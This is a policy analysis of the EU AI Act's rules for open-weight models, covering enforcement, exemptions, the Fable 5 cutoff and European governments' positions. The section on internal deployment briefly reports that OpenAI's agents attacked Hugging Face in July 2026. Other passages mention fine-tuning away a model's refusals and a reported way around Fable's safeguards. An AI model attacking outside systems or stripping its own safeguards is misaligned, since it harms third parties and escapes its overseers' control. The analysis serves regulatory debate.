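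On 9 November, more than ten weeks after the first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the replies, and Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step. By early December, no Article 92 evaluation, restriction, withdrawal or fine had become public. An open model published on the day of the first requests would have been available for download throughout that time.

This pace isn't unusual for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He also thinks the AI Office is understaffed, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

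For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission has to wait until 2 August 2027, when their providers must comply with the Act. By then, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B will have been public for three years.

### Who signed the Code

Several companies that have published open weights signed the Code of Practice, including Mistral, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon signed too. xAI, which has released the weights of some older models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

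Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Announcing the decision in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance by other means and might face closer scrutiny. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

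The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers, although they made six of the seven leading open models compared earlier. It is unclear whether any has joined since. They may not have refused outright as Meta did, but the Commission likewise can't hold them to the Code's more detailed promises.

### What publishers on Hugging Face say about the Act

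Most developers of open models are much smaller than these companies, and few of them mention the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the public repositories created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. The search covered more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), a million discussions and 73 million records of changes.

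Two researchers labelled every match by hand and agreed on 96% of the labels. Many matches were false, partly because "AIA", one of the search terms, is also the code for the Arosi language. Removing the false matches left 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, plus 41 discussions and 132 records of changes. Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 955 made a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Owners often claimed to comply or told users that compliance was their responsibility, and few explained how they had met the requirements.

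Mojica-Hanke and colleagues call for immediate action to close the gap between what people publish and what they document. The figures don't show how large that gap is. Most of the three million model repositories probably contain small or specialised models whose owners have no duties under Article 53. The search also missed anyone who published a copyright policy or training-data summary without naming the Act, and model cards not written in English.

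The researchers suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption, possibly by mistake. A model without any licence can't qualify, and they cite earlier work in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form.

Users don't do much to enforce the rules either. Fifteen discussions alleged a violation, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three. In another discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open image models, said they had retired both partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements. The Commission is not known to have asked them to.

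## Which models and actors does the rule miss?

The rule for systemic-risk models misses most people who modify a published model, specialised models that don't handle human language, some developers who keep their models off the EU market, and the sites that host the weights. It also leaves out military uses, and it is unclear how it treats research. Anyone the rule misses has no duty under it to test the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents or keep the model secure. The Act doesn't ban publishing a model, even for developers the rule covers.

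### People who modify a published model

Anyone who downloads open weights can train them further, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes the modifier responsible for the result. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute.

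| Original model | A modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Someone who modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore use up to 10^25 FLOP, as much as the systemic-risk threshold, without exceeding the compute threshold for modifiers.

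A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold has duties only for the modification. They must document what they changed, and their copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data they added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties of Article 55.

*Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a European Commission web page summarising the guidelines, presents the exclusion of minor changes as pragmatic. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model to answer customer emails would struggle to document the model as a developer would, let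 alone test whether it could help with biological weapons.

The rule protects such firms by a wide margin. Under the formula 6 × P × D, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10^25 a modifier could use in the first example. But someone could use the same amount of compute to remove the model's refusals or to train it on dangerous material that the developer had filtered out. The rule misses these changes because compute measures only the amount of training, and a little training on the wrong data can change the risk more than a lot of training on harmless data.

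The best defence of the rule is that the original provider should already have considered changes that take little compute. The European Commission shifts the safety duties to the modifier when a change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change affects the risk. This implies that smaller changes are foreseeable, so the provider of a systemic-risk model should test for them before publishing the weights.

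That defence fails if the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold, because then its provider had no duty to assess such risks. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the first company never crossed it and the second used less than a third of the original compute. If one company had done all the training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider, but it would first have to find out about the change.

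The Act has a separate rule for AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider. This rule could apply to a firm that turns an open model into a tool for ranking job applicants. It does little about a model that someone has fine-tuned for hacking, since criminal hacking isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses.

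If an international agreement prohibited publishing models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, outsiders wouldn't have the weights of those models to modify. The agreement would still need a rule for people who modify models just below the limit. The simplest rule would be to count all the compute used to train a set of weights, whoever did the training.

### Specialised models: the case of ESM3

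The company EvolutionaryScale developed ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for academic research. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

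*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that models like ESM3 are dangerous enough to regulate. It divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier. For example, an attacker with some expertise could screen thousands of protein variants on a computer for ones that are stable or that evade vaccines, before making any in a laboratory.

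Qureshi and colleagues make an argument about what is plausible and report no experiments. They admit that their ratings are subjective and that their model of an attack simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. They make a stronger case that someone should assess the danger than that the danger is high.

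The Act doesn't appear to require such an assessment, because only general-purpose models can legally count as having systemic risk. The definition requires "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify whether many tasks within one field are enough. ESM3, for example, can predict structures, generate sequences and identify functions, but all for proteins.

The recitals leave it unclear whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general, which seems to include ESM3. But Recital 99's examples of what general-purpose models generate are text, audio, images and video, and ESM3 generates proteins.

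The European Commission's guidelines make it harder to include ESM3. Their rough test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and they list models of physical systems as an example of what it excludes. The Commission explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of capabilities. This is a reasonable argument about breadth, but it doesn't address danger, since a narrow model can still help someone make a pathogen.

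The legislators seem to have had biological models in mind, since the designation criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission can use the annex only for general-purpose models, so that criterion may never apply to specialized biological models, which fit it best.

Qureshi and colleagues put the downloadable version's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, but that looks wrong. The 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report come to only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale would have had to go through the data about 15 times to reach 10^23. The higher number probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version fails the compute test as well as the language test, and dropping the language requirement wouldn't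 be enough to include it.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model.
- It could revise the guidelines to recognise models that do many tasks within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be designated under Annex XIII without being general-purpose.
- The EU could add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

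They consider the first option the easiest in the short term and would combine it with the second. The guidelines allow for it to some extent, because a model that fails the rough test can still, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality.

The fourth remedy is the most relevant to an international limit, because export controls already cover some biotechnology based on what it can do. However, EU controls generally don't apply to software in the public domain, so they might do little about weights that are already public. A limit of 10^25 FLOP wouldn't cover even the largest ESM3 model. To cover such models, governments would need a separate, lower limit for biology, or a test of what each model can do.

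### Releases that exclude the EU

The Act applies to the EU market, so a foreign developer can try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of that market. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a Korean firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines, the model enters the EU market with the app, and the American company is normally the model's provider. But if the American company has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in products meant for the EU, the Korean firm becomes the model's provider.

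Some licences contain such exclusions. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model whose weights the Chinese company published in December 2024, doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids using the model there. The Commission would probably consider this exclusion clear enough.

Meta's April 2025 terms for Llama 4 are less complete. They deny the licence to people who live in the EU and companies based there, but let Europeans use products that other companies build on the model. Under the guidelines, a developer is expected to exclude this kind of integration, so Meta would probably remain the provider.

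The European Commission wants all general-purpose models used in the Union to comply with the Act, and this should work fairly well for commercial products. Someone in the supply chain is always responsible, and a firm will hesitate to take over the duties for a model whose training it knows little about.

The rule works poorly against individual misuse. A licence doesn't stop a person in Paris from downloading a file, and its terms won't deter a criminal. An international limit on release would have to apply to publication anywhere in the participating countries, whatever market the developer is targeting. Weights published in a country that hadn't joined would still be available in all the others.

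### Research and non-commercial releases

The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes prototypes. The legislators wanted to respect freedom of science and avoid burdening research.

Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that publishing a model's weights can end its protection under the scientific exemption. On their reading, the exemption covers a laboratory that uses its own model or supplies it directly to a research partner, but not one that posts the model for everyone, which can count as placing it on the market. Yet publishing models alongside papers is common in machine learning, and major conferences encourage it.

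A university that releases a model under a qualifying licence would have the open-source exemption, and few universities can afford the 10^25 FLOP of training compute at which they would normally lose it. Wernick and Meding's warning that researchers could face the same requirements as Meta or Google is therefore too strong for most open models.

A university might have no duties under the Act, because making a model available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. A non-profit can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count as commercial.

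Wernick and Meding think "commercial" should include professional activity in general, because the Act names public authorities among possible providers and aims to protect fundamental rights as well as product safety. The ordinary meaning of the word supports the narrower view. There is no case law yet, but the European Commission gives a hint in a footnote to the guidelines, where it explains why it raised its compute threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP. The examples below that figure came from academic groups and research non-profits that trained models only for research, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

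The commercial test could exempt a wealthy enthusiast who publishes a powerful model on principle and has no business connected with it. This is unlikely while training is so expensive, but the cost of training a model to a given capability tends to fall. A downloaded copy can do the same things whether or not its publisher earns money, so the test would be a poor basis for an international limit. A compute threshold set above ordinary academic work would protect researchers without exempting everyone who gives models away.

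### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The main reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a contractor builds an open model into software only for an army's intelligence analysts, the Act's rules for AI systems don't apply to that software.

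The military exclusion matters less for open weights. A public release can hardly be exclusively military, because civilians can download the model too. A company that publishes a model's weights therefore can't avoid its duties just because a defence ministry is one of its customers.

European governments excluded their own military systems from the Act, so it provides no evidence of what limits they would accept on those systems. An international agreement that covered only the publication of models might avoid much of this difficulty, since armed forces seldom want to publish their best models.

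### Models that never leave the company

The rule may cover some unpublished models. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would include an unreleased model that an AI company used to screen job applicants in Dublin.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues more broadly that using a model internally can trigger the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, if three claims hold. First, a company that wants to use a model for serious work has to connect it to tools and data, which makes it part of an AI system. Second, the Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, including "for own use in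 the Union". Third, under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system.

There are good objections. The article on the Act's scope covers placing AI systems on the market or putting them into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect anyone's rights. A company that uses a model only in California isn't obviously using it in the Union.

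The research exemption could protect companies that use a model to develop its successors. Pistillo thinks it rarely would, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product development and the exemption applies only when scientific research is the sole purpose. He still calls the Act's application to internal use an open question.

The question of whether the Act covers models used only in-house became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. It warns that companies can't assume in-house models fall outside the Act.

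On the broad reading, a developer might have to assess a model's risks months before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An international limit on publishing weights wouldn't cover this internal use, so governments worried about it would need a separate rule.

### Repositories and cloud hosts

If a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company runs, the European Commission considers the developer the provider. Hugging Face therefore has no duties under Articles 53 to 55 for models that others post there. This follows from the Act's definition of a provider and spares repositories from testing millions of uploads.

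The Digital Services Act does require repositories to let people report illegal content, to act on the reports and to explain any removal to the uploader. A host can become liable if it knows that content is illegal and leaves it up, but EU law forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

These rules are useful against a model built to produce child sexual abuse material, but much less so against a general-purpose model with strong hacking capabilities, because publishing such a model can be legal. It is also unclear whether a host would have to treat weights as illegal content if the model's developer had skipped the tests in Article 55.

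Companies that rent out computing power also count as hosts when they store customers' files. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud providers to manage risks to their own networks and report significant incidents. Neither law requires them to check how much compute a customer's model used or whether the customer has removed the model's safeguards.

The AI Act also provides no way to trace copies of a model. It doesn't require identifying marks in weights, a register of downloads or reports from people who pass a model on. For conduct abroad, the Commission depends largely on what providers tell it, including their own estimates of training compute. It can't watch training runs in other countries. If a developer never notifies it, the Commission may find out only through a whistleblower, a benchmark or the press.

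Under an international limit on release, repositories could take on a larger role by refusing any model above the limit until its developer showed that it had met the conditions. A few large sites handle much of the traffic, so this would make dangerous models harder to find and slower to spread. But developers can release models without a repository. Mistral first published Mixtral in December 2023 as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so no central site could have refused it.

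## What have European governments said and signed since?

None of the main international texts on AI that European governments signed between 2024 and early 2026 requires countries to restrict the release of model weights. In June 2026, a US order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models for about 18 days. Since then, much of the European debate has been about losing access to AI. The EU amended the AI Act that summer but kept its rules for general-purpose models, which do not ban open release at any level of compute.

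### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a related model with the same underlying capabilities but fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees, and the company had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

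The order was an export control, a tool the US had mostly used in AI to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so this is mostly the company's account.

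Some European organisations lost access to a security tool as well as a chatbot. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and health systems.

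According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the US let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored access to both models. It also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

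Anthropic could comply within hours because both models ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, existing copies would have kept working. That is a problem for regulators, but it guarantees a European hospital or carmaker that no foreign government can switch its model off. The Act justifies open source by its benefits to research, innovation and growth, and the Fable 5 episode gave a further reason, security of supply.

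The episode also gives supporters of limits on release an argument. A government found what it considered a security problem in a model and cut off access worldwide in a day, which would be impossible if the weights were public. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts, which it said this order lacked.

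### France

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 summit of large industrial democracies at Évian five days after the order. According to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), he called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if the US switched off access, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

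Macron supported some restrictions on access. He called for better regulation to keep advanced models away from authoritarian regimes that could threaten France's cybersecurity, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*, which cites Bloomberg. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that he called for international regulation of AI at the close of the summit.

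The leaders also discussed a system of "trusted partners". A diplomat told Bloomberg that governments and national cybersecurity agencies would vet organisations before they could use the most advanced models. Clubic, citing Reuters, reports that countries as well as companies might qualify. The summit ended without an agreement.

A trusted-partner system would limit use of a model to approved partners, including France. It would only work for hosted models, because anyone can download public weights without passing a check. If Macron wants to keep the most capable models from authoritarian governments, he has a reason to oppose publishing the weights of such models, including French ones. But he also wants a French industry that doesn't depend on Washington, and Mistral, its leading company, publishes the weights of its largest model. The reported remarks from Évian include nothing on this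 conflict and no proposal to restrict open release.

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government but does not set policy, took a clearer position in favour of openness. In its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the Council complains of growing distrust towards open-weight models, which it attributes to the US government and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, among others. It argues that large technology companies encourage talk of catastrophic risk because it justifies leaving the best models to a few firms, and that scientists are far from agreeing on the danger. It also says that open models let outsiders audit AI independently and give them tools against disinformation and online abuse.

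The Council can't easily dismiss the danger as a commercial story, because the same note describes the loss of Mythos 5 as a first-order vulnerability for Europe, given how useful the model is in cybersecurity. A model that good at finding flaws for defenders would also help attackers. The Council could still argue that defenders gain more than attackers from open access, but it doesn't make that separate claim in the note.

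Before the cutoff, French policy had moved towards lighter regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron promised simpler rules and said Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. At a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty that November, France and Germany jointly called for a 12-month delay to the Act's high-risk rules. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and border control, so the delay would not have affected anyone publishing a model's weights.

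### Germany, Italy and other states

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz was more diplomatic than Macron about the US order. Before the G7 talks, he said he hoped for close coordination with the American government because the potential of the new technologies should be available to all countries. Such access could come through open weights or through American companies selling to everyone. Germany has supported open source mainly to reduce its public administration's dependence on foreign software. Its 2025 coalition agreement commits the government to both open source and digital sovereignty.

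Italy passed the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU in September 2025. As a sovereignty measure, Law 132/2025 directs public bodies to favour AI suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres. It also rules out duties for general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act, so it adds no national condition on their release.

Some European governments fund open models. In January 2025, Spain presented ALIA, a public family of models whose largest version has 40 billion parameters. Under the formula 6 × P × D used earlier, that version would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,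 almost two thirds of the threshold. Both projects show government support for open weights, but neither required a government to decide whether to support publishing a model above the threshold.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called in June 2025 for a pause in applying the AI Act because common standards were missing. He objected to the burden of the Act in general, so his statement gives little indication of what Sweden would think of a narrow international limit on a few very large models.

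Euronews (2026) reported that European governments were also far from agreeing on how far to go, or how much to spend, to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. A government that won't pay for a domestic alternative has more reason to protect its companies' access to other countries' open models.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. The government relies instead on voluntary cooperation with companies, much of it through the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

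The institute has also studied how to make open models safer. Its researchers worked with the non-profit EleutherAI to train models on data after filtering out material about biological threats. In results published in 2025, the models resisted fine-tuning meant to restore this knowledge, on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The models were small, with just under 7 billion parameters, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Such research fits a policy of making publication safer, though a government could also use it to set conditions for release.

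In foreign policy, the UK puts more weight on security than the summit texts do. It refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, and a government spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Critics suspected that the UK simply wanted to stay close to the US, which also refused to sign. If the official explanation is sincere, the UK might be more willing to sign a specific security agreement than a broad declaration.

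The UK also has to decide how to treat Chinese open models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises the UK not to copy any tighter US restrictions on Chinese AI, arguing that some US measures may help American companies compete but do little to govern what the technology can do.

### European companies and Chinese open models

European companies were already using Chinese models before the US order. At a technology conference in Paris in June, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision said they already mixed American, Chinese and European models, according to Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Siemens named DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among the models it uses. The order strengthened the case for spreading risk across suppliers and made some companies do so faster.

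Orange compared running a Chinese model on European servers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, since the model doesn't send data abroad. The comparison works for control over data and continued access, but less well for safety, because a buyer can inspect a painting, while nobody can yet reliably find every hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

Realtid's *Företag i väst väljer kinesisk AI*, relaying the Financial Times, gives lower costs and less dependence on American suppliers as the two main reasons Western companies are interested in Chinese models. The best American models have become more expensive to use, and several suppliers have replaced fixed subscriptions with usage-based pricing.

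Europe offers few alternatives among open models. Octave Klaba, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones remained. Mistral's releases show that he was exaggerating, but the Atlantic Council finds that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. In August, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the five best.

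In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS says most European businesses still put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty. Many still rely on large American cloud companies. The executives in Paris show that major companies now accept Chinese models, but not that most of European industry has moved to them.

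Critics object that Europe would replace one dependence with another. Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, accepts that Chinese models are cheap and capable but thinks the choice of partner decides basic questions of security policy. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe needs alternatives to both American closed models and Chinese open ones. The two kinds of dependence differ, because a company that loses access to a hosted American model can no longer use it, while one that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it but may never get a better version.

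The Decoder reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to high-performance models, both closed and open. Officials were still debating the scope, and any rules might cover only future models. If China stopped new open releases, European companies would still have the weights already released, but American and Chinese models would keep improving.

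Europe would therefore give up more by accepting an international release limit than it would have in late 2023, when the AI Act's systemic-risk exception applied to no published open model. In autumn 2026, a ban on publishing models above 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered Kimi K3 and possibly several others that European companies could use. Governments would have to weigh the security benefit against the loss of models that their companies regard as insurance.

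### The Commission's support for open source

The European Commission enforces the Act and also promotes open-source AI. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European products, especially open-source AI. Through the Digital Europe programme, the Commission gives about €20 million to OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 universities, companies and computing centres develop open language models for European languages. Under its plans for public "AI factories", companies and researchers get access to supercomputers, whether they develop open or closed models.

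In June 2026, the Commission followed with a package on technological sovereignty. It includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels for assessing how secure and sovereign a cloud or AI system is. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the aim is that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. A model that an authority runs from downloaded weights on European servers would seem to meet that aim well. The proposal is not yet law, so Parliament and the Council can still change it.

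These policies are consistent with the Act's treatment of large open models, since the Commission can fund open models and still require the developer of a very capable one to test it. But the policies give the Commission an interest in open release, which could make it reluctant to negotiate a general prohibition. An agreement that allowed open release of smaller models and restricted only the most dangerous ones would conflict less with its spending.

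### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In 2026, the EU had an opportunity to weaken the rules for general-purpose models through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament and the Council agreed on it in early May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. Because the agreement came more than a month before the Fable 5 cutoff, the law isn't evidence of how that episode changed governments' views.

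The largest change was to the rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which would have applied from August 2026. Mondaq gives the new dates and explains that the delay allows time for technical standards:

| Rules | New date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as employment, education and border management | 2 December 2027 |
| AI as a safety component in products under EU product law | 2 August 2028 |
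| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The Omnibus left Articles 53 to 55 unchanged, including the exception for open models with systemic risk. The Commission's powers to enforce those articles began on 2 August 2026 as planned, six days after the Omnibus took effect.

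Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay may permanently exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the new deadline, unless someone changes them significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by a later date. Providers of older general-purpose models have no such exemption and must comply by August 2027. Legislators were therefore stricter with models than with many of the systems built on them, the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy had demanded in November 2023.

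The Omnibus shows that European governments, which may now support the model rules, were at least willing to accept them at a time when many politicians wanted less regulation. Agence Europe reports that in Parliament, the liberal Renew group and three groups further to the right complained that the simplification didn't go far enough, while the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

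But governments may have left the model rules alone for less flattering reasons. There was less reason to delay these rules, because they had already applied for a year and had a Code of Practice, while the high-risk rules lacked technical standards. The model rules also affect few companies, the largest of them American or Chinese, so governments may have focused on rules that worried thousands of domestic manufacturers and employers. The survival of the model rules is therefore fair evidence that Europe accepts testing and reporting duties for very large open models, but it doesn't show whether Europe would accept a ban on releasing them, because the law the Omnibus left in place contains no such ban.

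### What Europe has signed

European governments have signed several international texts on AI since the deal on the AI Act. The texts differ in legal force, and none requires a test or permit before a model is published.

| Text | Legal force | Closest provision to a release condition |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Voluntary | Governments aim to identify thresholds for severe risk |
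| Council of Europe AI convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Binding on parties once in force | Each party considers whether to ban certain uses of AI |
| UN Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Voluntary | None; it counts open AI models among "digital public goods" |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Voluntary | None |
| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary | None |

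The Seoul statement came closest to a limit on dangerous models. The EU, France, Germany, Italy and the UK were among those that supported work on shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. At the same summit, 16 companies, including Mistral, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The AI Act's Code of Practice later took a similar approach. The Seoul text did not single out open weights, but a government that accepts such thresholds accepts in principle that some models may be too risky to release.

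Governments didn't develop the idea much further at the next two summits, in Paris and Delhi. About 60 countries and organisations, including France, Germany, Italy, China and the EU, signed the Paris statement. It calls for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, and warns against market concentration, but sets no thresholds. The French AI and Digital Council describes "AI for all" as a central theme of both summits. That theme favours wide access, though a country can support it and still want exceptions for the most dangerous models.

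The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these texts designed to bind its parties. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its convention requires parties to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks. The EU and the UK signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In mid-2025, no signatory had ratified it.

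Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about open weights, and a government could ratify it and still let developers publish every model. The convention mainly addresses uses of AI, and each party can choose how to deal with risks from private companies. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence. They must assess whether they need to ban uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, but the convention doesn't require them to ban any.

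### Who could commit Europe to a treaty

Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the EU to conclude treaties in its own right in several cases, including when an agreement is likely to affect common EU rules or alter their scope. In that case, Article 3(2) lets only the EU conclude the agreement. Otherwise, a member state could promise foreign governments something that conflicts with EU law.

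A treaty that required a regulator's approval before anyone published a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would alter common EU rules, because the AI Act lets providers publish such a model without approval. The EU would probably have exclusive power over that part of the treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a useful precedent. The EU signed it because its subject overlaps with the AI Act, and member states did not sign separately.

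Article 218 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council authorises them and can give instructions.
2. The Commission normally negotiates for the Union.
3. The Council decides whether to sign.
4. Parliament gives or refuses its consent, which the treaty would need because Parliament and the Council legislate jointly on the internal market.
5. The Council concludes the agreement.

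The Council would normally decide by qualified majority, so France alone could not veto such a treaty. France would need the same kind of blocking minority that it, Germany and Italy nearly had in the final vote on the Act. Any member state, the Commission, the Council or Parliament could ask the Court of Justice beforehand whether the agreement was compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court objected, the agreement could not enter into force unless its parties changed it or the EU changed its own treaties.

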